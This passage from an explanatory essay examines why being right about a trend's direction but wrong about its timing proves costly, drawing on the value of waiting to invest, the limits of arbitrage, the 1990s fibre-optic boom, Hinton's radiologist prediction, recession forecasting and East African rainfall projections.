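Waiting gives up $55 if the price rises and avoids a loss of $400 if it falls. The freedom to wait is worth $173.

If a directional forecast makes the firm 80% sure that the price will rise, building now is worth $1,200 and waiting is worth $1,236, so it should still wait. It should build now only if it is more than 88% sure. A firm can therefore have good evidence that the price will rise and still do better by waiting.

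How far the price might rise doesn't affect whether a firm should wait to build. A firm that builds now and one that builds next year after a rise both sell at the higher price, so a larger rise adds the same amount to both options. The size of the possible fall does matter, because only a firm that waited can avoid it. Siddiqui credits this "bad news principle" to Ben Bernanke, who published it in 1983. With even odds and a possible fall of 50%, the firm should build at once only if today's price is above $249. If the price might fall by 75%, that threshold rises to $388. A forecast of a bigger boom is therefore no reason to build sooner, though evidence that the worst case is mild would be.

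Further uncertainty raises the threshold again. If the price can move in the second year as well as the first, the firm should build at once only if the price is above $301. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) models a project whose benefits and cost both fluctuate continuously. In its simulations, with reasonable parameter values, it was best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost.

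### When waiting doesn't pay

According to Pindyck, waiting has value only if the investment is hard to reverse and the investor can still make it later. If the firm could resell the factory for what it cost, it could build now and sell if the price of its product fell. If its only choice were now or never, it should build now and take the $600. A firm has little time to wait when a patent is about to expire or a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

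Waiting is also worthwhile only if the investor learns something from it. If the firm were going to build next year whatever happened, waiting would only delay the same $600 by a year, making it worth $545 today. Sometimes a firm can learn only by starting, and Siddiqui notes that it can be worth beginning the first phase of a difficult project to find out how much it will cost.

An investor who is certain of a trend's direction can still act on it in stages. Siddiqui's example is a power company whose demand will grow by 100 megawatts in each of the next two years. It can build a 200-megawatt coal plant now, or a 100-megawatt oil plant now and another next year. If fuel prices are fixed, coal is cheaper overall, at $579 million against $611 million. But if the yearly cost of running the second oil plant, $20 million, will either rise to $30 million or fall to $10 million by next year, the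 company does best to build one oil plant now and choose between oil and coal next year, at an expected cost of $555 million. Small plants cost more per megawatt, but they let the company delay half of the decision until it knows which way the running cost has moved.

For encryption, the two arguments conflict. The value of waiting is that an agency may get better-tested standards. But a secret that an adversary has copied and decrypted can't become secret again, so delay can also do irreversible harm. In the factory example, the firm that waits gives up only one year's sales.

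### Paying for the wait

Someone who prepares early, even for good reasons, will probably have to wait before the preparation is needed. If the tanker town starts its pipeline today, it will be ready in year 3. If the wells last until year 15, the town will have spent €12 million on an idle pipeline. If it can afford only five idle years, it will run out of money in year 8, and there is a 41% chance that the wells will still be working then.

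Investors often face this problem, and *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows that it can ruin even someone who is certain to be right. Arbitrage is buying something in one market while selling the same thing at a higher price in another. The paper's example is a pair of contracts to deliver the same German bonds on the same day, one trading in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt has to put down a deposit of 6,500 marks and will make 5,000 by the delivery date. But if the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 first, the exchange immediately demands another 5,000 marks. A trader who can't pay has to give up the position at a loss, despite knowing that the two prices would meet and by what date.

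Most professionals trade with other people's money, which makes it harder to hold a position while they wait. Clients see the losses but can't tell whether the manager is unlucky or incompetent, so some of them rationally withdraw their money. Shleifer and Vishny give a numerical example in which an asset that will certainly be worth 1.00 sells for 0.90 because other traders are too pessimistic. Fund managers put all their money, 0.20, into it. The pessimism deepens and the price falls to 0.76. After the loss and the withdrawals, the managers have 0.164 left, so they must sell some of their holding at 0.76. The gain from holding the asset until it is worth 1.00 has risen from 11% to 31%, but they now own less of it.

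Shleifer and Vishny acknowledged that clients may be slow to withdraw, but replied that lenders often demand repayment as soon as prices fall. Some funds lock money in for one to three years, but they argued that few clients accept long lock-ups. They also doubted that outsiders with fresh money would step in, because outsiders seldom understand a specialised market well enough to enter it in a crisis. They expected clients to be more patient with established funds than with new ones.

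Julian Robertson's hedge fund firm, Tiger Management, grew from $8.8 million in 1980 to $21 billion in 1998 and earned its investors 31.7% a year after fees, according to the closing letter that CNNMoney (2000) published. In the late 1990s Robertson avoided internet shares and bought cheap shares in older industries. In the letter, dated 30 March 2000, he called the technology boom a pyramid "destined for collapse" but wrote that he had "no advantage" in predicting when it would collapse. Clients had withdrawn $7.7 billion since August 1998. He closed the funds and returned the remaining money.

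Technology shares fell soon afterwards, as Lincoln Daily News' *Julian Robertson's second dalliance with investors disappoints* recounts. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index had peaked earlier that month. Robertson was right about the direction but gave up within weeks of the turn.

Tiger's case is imperfect evidence because impatience with the fund's view of technology explains only part of the withdrawals. Fortune (2022) reports that a losing bet on the Japanese yen in 1998 had also driven clients away. Tiger's assets fell from $21 billion to $6 billion in 18 months, with roughly half of the drop due to withdrawals and the rest to losses.

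Robertson could probably have waited longer with a smaller position, more cash or clients who couldn't leave, though each would have lowered his profit if the turn had come quickly. Kelly's gambler stakes only part of his money for a similar reason, but each of his bets ends after one game, whereas Robertson had to keep paying for a bet with no set end date.

### How much a "directional" decision needs to know about the date

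Each of these rules uses a different piece of information about the date.

| Rule | What the decision-maker must know about timing | What can stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Early and late costs | One percentile of the date, which the cost ratio picks out, and the lead time | The rest of the distribution |
| Mosca's inequality | An early date with a probability attached, the migration time and the secrecy time | The median and all later dates |
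| Value of waiting | When the uncertainty will clear, and what a delay until then costs | How far the price might rise |
| Staying power | A late date with a probability attached, and how long the money will last | The early dates |

One person may need two dates from the same forecast. The tanker town uses the early end of the engineers' range to decide when to start and the late end to decide how much money to set aside. The median, which people most often ask forecasters for, is the right date to aim for only when being early is as bad as being late.

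A planner with no dates can still act if being early costs almost nothing. $h/(h+b)$ is then close to zero, so the best date to be ready is the earliest date on which the need could arise. Most projects include some steps like this. The town can survey the pipeline's route this year for a tiny fraction of the cost of building it, which shortens the lead time for the rest. The NSA's advice includes listing every place where an organisation uses the old encryption, which is useful whether the machine arrives in 2030 or 2050 and whichever new standard survives.

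## What has it cost to be right about the direction and wrong about the date?

In the 1980s, researchers at MIT's Media Lab expected people to carry small networked computers everywhere. Stewart Brand described their projects in a 1988 book, and decades later Gwern's essay *Timing Technology* found the book's predictions remarkably accurate. The researchers were right about what would happen but a few years off about when, and hardly any of the people who later grew rich from these technologies appear in the book.

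### Pet food, pocket computers and headsets

Pets.com, an online pet store of the dot-com boom, raised about $300 million before its shares fell to almost nothing. Its backers were right that Americans would buy pet food online, and Chewy, which mostly sells pet food, was worth about $30 billion in mid-2021. General Magic, founded in 1989, imagined a world of small, networked touchscreen devices much like smartphones. But smartphones didn't take off until the mid-2000s, and most of the profit went to two latecomers, Apple and Google.

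The early companies couldn't fix this by spending more. People foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, but a usable headset needs small, sharp, cheap screens, which became available only after manufacturers had made billions of smartphones. The people best placed to see the problem had little reason to mention it. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, said that researchers don't want to publish a paper concluding that their field is useless for now and that they should have no job for 20 years.

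Gwern doesn't think waiting helps either, because a good idea always attracts hopeful founders. When conditions become right, someone is already trying and takes most of the market. In the early-late cost model, each year of lateness costs the same amount, but in a market like this, a company six months late may lose as much as one ten years late.

The case against launching late is weaker than the case against launching early. Google was, by the essay's count, about the 20th search engine. Facebook came after Friendster and MySpace, and Zoom came years after Skype. The claim that these companies launched at exactly the right moment can't be tested, because our only evidence for it is that they won. The examples do support the narrower claim that the winner is seldom the company that saw the trend first.

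Even certainty about the outcome may be hard to use. Suppose someone had known in 2000 that the founder of the most successful social network would be worth $10 billion by 2010. Facebook didn't exist yet, and nobody could buy shares in social networks as a whole. Similarly, an investor in 1909 who was sure about cars still had to guess when to invest and which of 272 car companies to choose. Three came to dominate the industry, and two of those later went bankrupt.

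Gwern therefore advises those who can place many bets, such as venture capital funds and research agencies, to spread their money over many ideas and keep returning to the ones that failed. This advice is modeled on Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. It picks each option with a probability equal to the current estimated chance that the option is the best one, so an option that keeps failing is tried less and less often but never ruled out. A fund might retry an idea like online pizza delivery after 2.5 years, then after another 5, 10 and 20.

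On that schedule a fund pays for only four more attempts in 37.5 years, which limits its loss if the idea is bad. But if conditions become right in year eight, the fund doesn't try again until year 17.5, and a rival has probably taken the market by then. Gwern also suggests trying again whenever computing costs have fallen tenfold. That seems better where it is possible, because it ties the retry to what was holding the idea back.

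Some readers of the essay disagreed with Luckey's claim that someone could have built the Oculus headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars. One had tried to design a very similar headset in 2011 and found that the phone screens of the time were not quite good enough. This reader gave up, and a year later much sharper screens were standard. General Magic had made the opposite mistake, while this reader looked at how good screens were and not at how fast they were improving. Another reader thought a crude version for software developers had been possible in 2008 and could have brought the consumer headset forward by a few years from 2016.

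Another objection was that the timing had been fine and only the money to invest was missing. In late 2005, one reader had urged a wealthy relative to put $100,000 into Google and $100,000 into the Chinese search engine Baidu. The relative refused. Over ten years Google's shares rose about sixfold and Baidu's thirtyfold, so the $200,000 would have become about $3.6 million. Someone else replied that people who write down all their predictions, not just the ones they remember decades later, are often surprised by their record.

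### How fast was the internet growing?

Stories about start-ups rarely include the forecast the founders relied on. The forecasts behind the American fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s are better documented because companies, regulators and researchers argued publicly about a single number.

By 1997, more than 40 million people regularly used the internet. Nobody seriously doubted that traffic would keep rising, but people disagreed about how fast. The popular claim was that it doubled every three or four months. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, an analysis from AT&T's research laboratory in about 2001, found that traffic on the main American networks had roughly doubled every year since early 1997.

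Anyone could have checked the faster figure. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold a year, or almost 17 million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. The main network carried about 15 terabytes a month in late 1994, so by the end of 2000 growth at that rate would have given each of 500 million users about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users then had modems that ran at 28,000 bits per second at best, and they were online for less than an hour a day.

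Traffic did briefly grow that fast in 1995 and 1996. In April 1998 a US Commerce Department paper repeated the 100-day figure and attributed it to UUNET, one of the largest network operators, according to a message in NANOG's *off-topic* (2010), a thread on a mailing list for network engineers. In another message in *off-topic*, Odlyzko (2010) explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about their own network's capacity, not about internet traffic. People had mistaken a true statement about one company's expansion for a measure of how fast demand was growing across the industry.

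By the summer of 2002 many of the builders were bankrupt. Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that companies had by some estimates increased capacity five hundredfold, while demand had doubled "merely every year" (*Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*, 2006). The table shows how long traffic takes to grow 500-fold at different growth rates. The last row uses the middle of the range that analysts were forecasting for 2001.

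| Speed of growth | Growth in one year | Time to grow 500-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 months | 16-fold | 2.2 years |
| Doubling every 100 days | 12.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| Doubling every year | 2-fold | 9 years |
| 65% a year | 1.65-fold | 12.4 years |

A company that borrowed for a 2.5-year wait was facing one of nine years or more. Its directional forecast was correct throughout.

### Level 3

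Level 3 Communications began in 1997 and was among the most ambitious builders. Silverman and Huntsberger (2001) report in their Harvard Business School teaching case, *Level (3) Communications in 2001*, that it spent more than $10 billion on construction. It finished its 16,000-mile American network in January 2001, three months ahead of schedule. A few months earlier, its chief executive, James Crowe, had told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and cited this as proof that fibre supply couldn't meet demand.

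Level 3 planned to cut its prices by about 50% a year and expected demand to triple in response, which would have raised revenue by 50%. If demand only doubled, revenue would stay flat, and if demand grew by 65% a year, revenue would shrink by about 17% a year. Level 3 could still have grown by taking customers from its rivals, but they were counting on doing the same.

The potential capacity of each fiber strand also grew faster than traffic, because engineers were learning to split the light into more channels and make each channel faster. Based on Silverman and Huntsberger's figures, it rose 16-fold, from about 100 billion bits per second in 1998 to nearly 1,600 billion at the end of 2000, while traffic rose perhaps four- to eightfold. Total world demand in 2000 was about 5,400 billion bits per second, so four strands with the latest equipment could have carried all of it, and a typical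 cable held 96.

Most of this capacity was only potential. Fibre without the electronics to send signals through it is called dark, and equipping a single channel across a national network cost $90 million to $100 million. Companies could delay that spending until they had customers, but they had to pay for all the digging and laying before they could carry a single call. That work accounted for more than 70% of the cost of a typical $3 billion network.

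Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* cites two analysts who put average use of the networks at about 3% of capacity, compared with about 15% between 1985 and 1990. They warned against reading too much into the 3%, because it left out the roughly 40% of capacity that operators hold in reserve for breakdowns and because data traffic at its peak might run at 20 times the average. If traffic doubled every year and nobody added capacity, use would rise from 3% to 15% in only 2.3 years, but even that could be too long for a company with interest to pay.

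### Being right about the pace as well

Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, planned for traffic to double each year. It went bankrupt even though it had both the direction and the pace right. A consultant on some of the later lawsuits wrote on the NANOG mailing list that the company had assumed rivals would struggle to get the special undersea fibre, the cable-laying ships and the permits. They didn't, and many of them entered the market because they believed the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Competition doesn't fully explain the bankruptcy, because the company's move into land networks also hurt it badly and it later got into accounting trouble.

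Still, the case differs from the pipeline example in the last section because the timing depends on what other people build. Other towns' pipelines don't change when the town's wells run dry, but in a market, the date at which a cable pays for itself depends on how many other people are laying one. A planner who forecasts demand perfectly can therefore lose money because somebody else forecast it badly.

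Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, concluded that companies had leased too much network capacity but had not built too much. He counted 19 national networks by 2001, almost all of which were bankrupt the following year. But more than half of the expansion consisted of swaps and leases, in which one company got the right to use space in another's pipes or some of its dark fibre, typically for 20 years. Only three large newcomers, Qwest, Level 3 and Williams, had joined the four established networks by building on a large scale. Measured by the routes that companies owned, the industry was as concentrated as one with eight equal firms, which is a lot for this kind of business but far fewer than 19.

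Leasing seems to suit a firm unsure of the date because it is a cheaper commitment, and it did make leaving easier. EPIK, one of the 19, shrank back to its home region of Florida when the market turned. But leasing was cheap for everybody, so a choice that was prudent for each firm made the whole industry more fragile. It let in the many competitors that drove prices down, including for the companies that had dug the trenches and couldn't leave.

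### The bill

Powell put the American losses at nearly 500,000 jobs and about $2 trillion of stock market value in two years, and the sector's debt at nearly $1 trillion. Worldwide, according to Noam (2006), telecom shares lost $4 trillion and network companies halved their investment. The industry stabilised in 2004.

Those totals overstate what the wrong date cost. Much of the lost share value had existed only because investors believed the forecast, and the cables were still there after it was gone. Fraud also contributed, since WorldCom, which owned UUNET, had inflated its profits by $3.8 billion. But fraud can't be the main explanation, because WorldCom's shares had already fallen from more than $60 to about a dollar by the day before it became public. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that the episode makes sense only in the context of the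 changes in technology and regulation that set it off. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened local and long-distance markets to new competitors just as the web was taking off.

Customers lost much less than investors did, and many gained. Prices fell, and Odlyzko noted that supply was growing faster than traffic, which made connections quicker and more reliable. Workers laid off by equipment makers and network companies had no such gains to offset their losses. Neither did lenders, who had made the same mistake about the date and would not have shared in the profits if the investments had gone well.

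### Adding capacity a step at a time

SWITCH, the network that connects Switzerland's universities, faced the same uncertain demand and handled it much more cheaply. In the 1990s, its link to the United States was usually its most expensive line. According to records Odlyzko obtained, traffic from the United States grew at a steady 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001.

SWITCH bought more capacity when its link filled up instead of trying to guess how much it would need in 2001. Its capacity grew 165% a year, faster than its traffic.

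| When | Capacity before (million bits per second) | Capacity after |
|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | 8 | 24 |
| Summer 2000 | 64 | 155 |
| End of November 2000 | 155 | 310 |

SWITCH was late to expand its transatlantic link at least once. By the end of 1998 the link was so congested that service had become very poor, and SWITCH then tripled the link's capacity. The delay meant some months of slow connections, but because transatlantic capacity kept getting cheaper, SWITCH paid less per bit for each upgrade than it would have if it had bought earlier.

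Other customers made the opposite mistake from Level 3 and planned for slow growth. Sellers of undersea capacity still offered 25-year contracts. With traffic doubling every year, a customer needs eight times as much capacity after three years and about a thousand times as much after ten, so the line is useful for about three of the 25 years. A buyer who correctly expected traffic to grow would still have paid for 22 years of a line too small to be useful.

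Level 3 couldn't use SWITCH's method. A customer can rent a bit more each year, but a builder has to dig the whole trench from New York to Chicago. The method also relies on someone else having built ahead of demand, so Swiss universities were among those who benefited from the overbuilding.

### Which cases people remember

These cases are a biased sample, because somebody had to think each one worth recording. Bankruptcies lead to hearings, lawsuits and teaching cases. A water company that builds a reservoir two years early, pays a little extra interest and then uses it for 60 years leaves few records outside its accounts. Collected stories about mistimed preparation therefore make preparing early look more dangerous than it is.

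Famous successes make acting early look safer than it is. Gwern describes how the founder of FedEx kept the planes flying by gambling the company's last money in Las Vegas, and how SpaceX and Tesla each came within days of bankruptcy. With slightly worse luck, all three companies would now be examples of being right about the direction but too early. Founders who gambled and lost are rarely written about. Gwern also observes that venture capital as a whole earns little more than the wider economy after adjusting for risk, which is a better guide to the odds than these stories.

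Hogendorn's list mostly avoids this problem because it covers the companies that reached or announced national coverage, whatever became of them. Almost all of the 19 networks on it failed. But they sold the same service to the same customers and faced the same collapse in prices, so their failures don't show how often people who act early on a correct forecast lose money. Measuring that would require a list of many unrelated bets, drawn up when people made them.

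The cases show how the loss happens. Pets.com, Level 3 and Global Crossing all had to commit most of their money at the start, and their backers couldn't or wouldn't wait. Global Crossing lost money even though its forecast was right, so the details of the forecasts mattered less than one might expect.

### The empty pipes

Level 3 also made one early preparation that turned out well. Other companies usually buried one or two conduits, the plastic pipes that hold the fibre, but Level 3 buried 12 and left several empty. Because manufacturers brought out better fibre every 18 to 24 months, it wanted to be able to blow new fibre through a spare pipe instead of digging again.

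Conduits made up only a few percent of the cost of a typical network. Suppose one more pipe cost 3% of $3 billion, or $90 million, while digging a new trench would cost $2.1 billion. The table shows the costs over 24 years at 8% interest, for an empty pipe and for a pipe that already has fibre in it.

| Paid for in 2001 | Cost in 2001 | Cost by 2025, with interest |
|---|---|---|
| An empty pipe | $90 million | $0.6 billion |
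| Fibre to fill it | $750 million | $4.8 billion |

The empty pipe costs $0.57 billion and digging again costs $2.1 billion, so the pipe is worth having if there is more than about a 27% chance that the company would otherwise have to dig again. Leaving fibre unused for that long costs more than twice as much as the new trench, and the fibre would be out of date by 2025. The forecast and the error about the date are the same in both rows.

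The pipes did wait about that long. Lumen, which now owns Level 3's network, has been filling them to meet demand from AI companies, Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* (2025) reports. Lumen plans to add 34 million miles of fibre between cities by the end of 2028, which would more than triple what it had. One mile of cable with 96 strands counts as 96 miles of fibre. The new cable fits twice as much fibre into the old pipes, according to Computer Weekly (2025). But Level 3 put spare pipes only where it was already digging, and Lumen is paying to use conduits on 55 more routes.

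None of this justifies the original $10 billion bet. Nobody in 1998 was planning for AI in 2025, and the early shareholders had waited a quarter of a century for it. Narcisi (2026) reported in *Lumen CEO* that AI was still a small part of the traffic on Lumen's public network in November 2026, although it had grown more than tenfold since April and the company had just signed another $700 million of contracts for private networks. But the pipes had cost so little that Level 3 didn't need a good forecast to justify them. It only had to be right that someone would eventually want more fibre along the same route.

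## How can a correct trend forecast lead to the wrong action?

Level 3 would probably have prospered if internet traffic had grown as fast as its chief executive believed. But some decisions would be wrong even with a more accurate date, because people also forecast a trend correctly and then draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### "People should stop training radiologists now"

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, gave that advice in a 2016 talk in Toronto. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that within five years, or perhaps ten, software would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about software from his prescription about how many doctors to train.

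The change came later than predicted, but the prediction was broadly right about the direction. In 2017 an AI model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By early 2026 American regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. In a randomised trial of breast screening with over 100,000 Swedish women, AI support cut radiologists' screen-reading work by 44%. Women screened with AI were also 12% less likely to be diagnosed with cancer in the years after the screening, ecancer reports, because the screening had caught more cancers.

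The profession grew anyway.

| United States | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists mainly treating patients | 36,493 (2016) | 37,068 (2019) |
| Radiologists enrolled with Medicare | 30,723 (2014) | 36,024 (2023) |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) |
| New training places a year | about 1,090 (2010) | 1,449 (2025) |

The first row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The second counts doctors who can bill Medicare and comes from Imaging Technology News (2024). The last two are from Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, which puts the growth in training places at about 33%. Programmes offered a record 1,478 places in 2026, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). The counts use different definitions, but all rose.

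Pay rose too. Mousa gives an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015, or roughly 10% more after inflation. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a survey average of $571,000. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open jobs for radiologists, and a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days. Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so a hospital that had followed the 2016 advice to stop training them would have run out of new ones in about 2022, during a shortage.

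### Why better software didn't mean fewer doctors

One explanation is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, teaching, and talking to other doctors and patients.

A correct trend forecast can also lead to the wrong action when demand is elastic, meaning that people use much more of something when it gets cheaper or faster. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 98% more productive at reading CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

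The two explanations work together. The table shows how much the number of scans must grow to keep every radiologist as busy as before, assuming that only the reading time per scan changes.

| Share of time spent reading | If AI halves reading time | If AI does all the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 22% | 56% |
| 90% | 82% | 900% |

American radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so the staff radiologists in the first row would still have had plenty to do if software had halved their reading time. A large share of those in the second row, whose work is closer to reading scans from home all day, would not have. Hinton seems to have had the second row in mind. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said he had based the prediction on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had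 taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

Liability and payment rules also slow replacement. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final read, and many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software made alone. Hinton told Warr in *Healthcare Is AI's Hardest Test* that nobody sues a doctor for failing to use an AI tool, but a doctor who uses one can be liable if it causes harm. Software also tends to do worse in hospitals than on the tests its makers report.

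These explanations lead to different expectations about radiologists' jobs. Patients will probably keep wanting more scans however good the software gets, but a legislature could change the payment rule within a year. Anyone who thinks the rules were the main protection for those jobs has less reason to be confident that they are safe.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that his prediction had the right general direction but was too fast and too narrowly focused on image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. In the 2026 interview he called it "a bad prediction", still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually, and did not know whether there would be fewer radiologists. That uncertainty is reasonable. Although the last ten years show that stopping training in 2016 would have been a mistake, a radiologist who starts training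 now may work into the 2060s. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* estimates that there will be 26% to 40% more radiologists in 2055 than in 2023, but it extrapolates from training places and retirements, so it is not evidence that hospitals will need them.

### Growth that runs out

Hinton's trend kept going. Others flatten, and early data often can't show that they will. Most things that spread, such as an infection or a new product, eventually run out of people to reach. The usual model is the logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

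$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \left(\frac{K}{N_0} - 1\right)e^{-rt}}.$$

Here $N_0$ is the starting number, $K$ the ceiling and $r$ the early growth rate. The growth rate at any moment is $r(1 - N/K)$, so when $N$ is 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of what it would be with no ceiling. In the next table, the number of customers starts at one and doubles every year at first.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
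|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

In year 5 the three columns differ by less than the error in most sales figures, so all three fit the first five years of data well, although they differ more than thirtyfold by year 15.

The total never falls in any column, so "the number of customers will rise" is correct throughout. But a company that makes the device each new customer buys depends on the yearly increase. With a ceiling of 1,000, the number of new customers peaks at 167 in year 10 and falls to 28 in year 15. A factory built in year 10 to supply 167 devices a year would be more than 80% idle five years later, even though the total had kept rising as forecast.

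### Recessions

Economies grow in most years, and forecasters rarely predict recessions. Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, found that of the 60 recessions around the world in the 1990s, private forecasters had predicted only two a year in advance. Loungani added on the blog The Unassuming Economist (2012) that forecasters had still not detected about 40 of them seven months before they began.

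Later data look much the same. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Of the 153 recessions, the consensus of private economists had predicted five by April of the year before, BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports. An and colleagues found that official forecasters did no better. Forecasters usually sensed that a recession year would be worse than others, but they missed how bad it would be until the year was almost over. They correctly forecast that growth would slow, but not that it would fall below zero.

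If the data covered every country in every year, about one year in ten was a recession. Someone who always predicted growth would have been right 89% of the time and missed all 153 recessions.

Some of this failure comes from asking forecasters to publish a single number. Suppose an economist gives a 70% chance that the economy will grow by 3% and a 30% chance that it will shrink by 3%. The published forecast would be the expected value, 1.2% growth, even though the economist thinks a recession is three times as likely as usual. Forecasters also copy each other. The San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* cites evidence from three countries that the previous month's consensus strongly influences individual forecasts. Recoveries are easier to predict than recessions.

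Forecasters' record also slightly understates their success, because nobody credits a forecast when a central bank sees a recession coming and prevents it by cutting interest rates. False alarms don't seem to be the main problem, at least in the United States. Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* counts ten recession signals from economists, of which eight matched a real recession and two, in 1988 and 2022, were false alarms. But most of the correct signals came after the downturn had begun, when a company that had borrowed to expand could no longer undo that decision.

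### Wetter in the models, drier on the ground

In the cases so far, forecasters could at least be confident of the trend's direction. In climate science, many models can agree on a direction that later observations contradict.

On some of the maps in its 2021 report, the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, has two more labels besides the robust one that came up earlier. It compares each model's change with natural variability, using the threshold

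$$1.645 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{20}} \times \sigma \approx 0.52\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of yearly values in a simulation without human influence. The square root is there because the change is the difference between two 20-year averages, and 1.645 makes a change that large unlikely to arise by chance. If yearly rainfall typically varies by 100 mm, a change must exceed 52 mm to count.

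| Label | Models whose change exceeds the threshold | Models that agree on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Robust signal | At least 66% | At least 80% |
| Conflicting signals | At least 66% | Less than 80% |
| No change or no robust signal | Less than 66% | Any share |

A simple average of the forecasts would be near zero both when the models predict little change and when they predict large changes in opposite directions. The second row lets a planner tell these cases apart.

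If 80% of models agree on the sign of a trend, that doesn't mean the sign has an 80% chance of being right. Research groups share code and make similar approximations, so their models can be wrong in the same way. If there is a one in four chance that all the models share a flaw that reverses the sign, that chance is the same whether there are five models or 45.

East Africa is the best-known cautionary example. Much of the region gets its main rains, the "long rains", from March to May. Most climate models projected that the long rains would increase as the planet warmed, but they decreased from the 1980s to about 2010. *Reconciling Past and Future Rainfall Trends over East Africa* (Rowell, Booth and colleagues, 2015) calls this mismatch the East African climate paradox and examines possible explanations.

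Natural variability may explain part of the East African drying. *A recent and abrupt decline in the East African long rains* (Lyon and DeWitt, 2012) linked a sudden drop around 1999 to a shift in Pacific temperatures. If that shift is the main cause, the drying may pass and the models may still be right about the end of the century. Air pollution may also contribute, because particles that reflect sunlight cool some regions more than others and so move the rain. This effect would fade as countries clean up their air.

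Or the models may be wrong. Many of them simulate heavier rainfall in the short rains than in the long rains, when the long rains are actually heavier, so their agreement about how the long rains will change deserves less trust. Many also project that the tropical Pacific will warm in a pattern that brings East Africa more rain, but the pattern over recent decades has been closer to the opposite.

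Wainwright, Marsham and colleagues (2019) found that the long rains were starting later and ending earlier, but that rainfall on a typical day within the season had not decreased. An explanation must therefore account for the timing of the season as well as the total rainfall.

The Horn of Africa's long rains, which fall from March to May, partly recovered in the 2010s, but the region then had five failed rainy seasons in a row between 2020 and 2022. A herder or water ministry that had trusted the projected direction and prepared only for wetter long rains would have suffered badly, even if the models turn out to be right about 2100.

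### When people act on the forecast

Unlike rain, students respond to published forecasts. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* reports a survey of 101 medical students in São Paulo. Of these, 26 had at some point considered radiology, and 11 of those 26 had given up the idea because of AI. In France, radiology fell from the most popular specialty in 2012 to seventh in 2017. *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology* links the fall to talk about AI, but most of that period came before Hinton's remark.

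Suppose a country trains 1,000 radiologists a year and software will cut the need to 800. Then 200 fewer students a year should choose radiology. But they all hear the same forecast, and none of them knows how the others will react. If 500 go elsewhere, the country will be short of 300 radiologists a year and pay will rise. The forecast was right, but the students who acted on it gave up a better-paid job. Because training takes years, nobody discovers the error until several more classes have made the same choice. Fibre builders made the opposite mistake in the 1990s, when they all built for the same growing demand and together built too much.

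American radiology has mostly avoided this so far. The pool of applicants for diagnostic radiology has shrunk by 15.5% since 2023, according to APDR, an association of radiology programme directors. But Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) reports that programmes still filled at least 98% of their places in 2025. As long as applicants outnumber places, losing some of them doesn't reduce the number of radiologists. The evidence that AI caused the decline is also weak, since applicant numbers were higher in 2023, seven years after Hinton's advice, than they are now.

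A forecast can also cause what it predicts. In 1948, the sociologist Robert K. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy and used a bank as an example. A false rumour that the bank is about to fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail.

A forecast can also lead to the wrong action after people prevent what it warned about. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public changed anything. Both did, and the United Kingdom had recorded about 41,000 deaths by the end of August. We can't tell from these two numbers whether the estimate was too high, because it assumed that no one would respond. Nor can we tell how much the lockdown achieved, since many people had started to stay at home before it began. A government that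 took the low death toll as proof that the danger had been exaggerated would lift its precautions too soon.

### Writing down the steps

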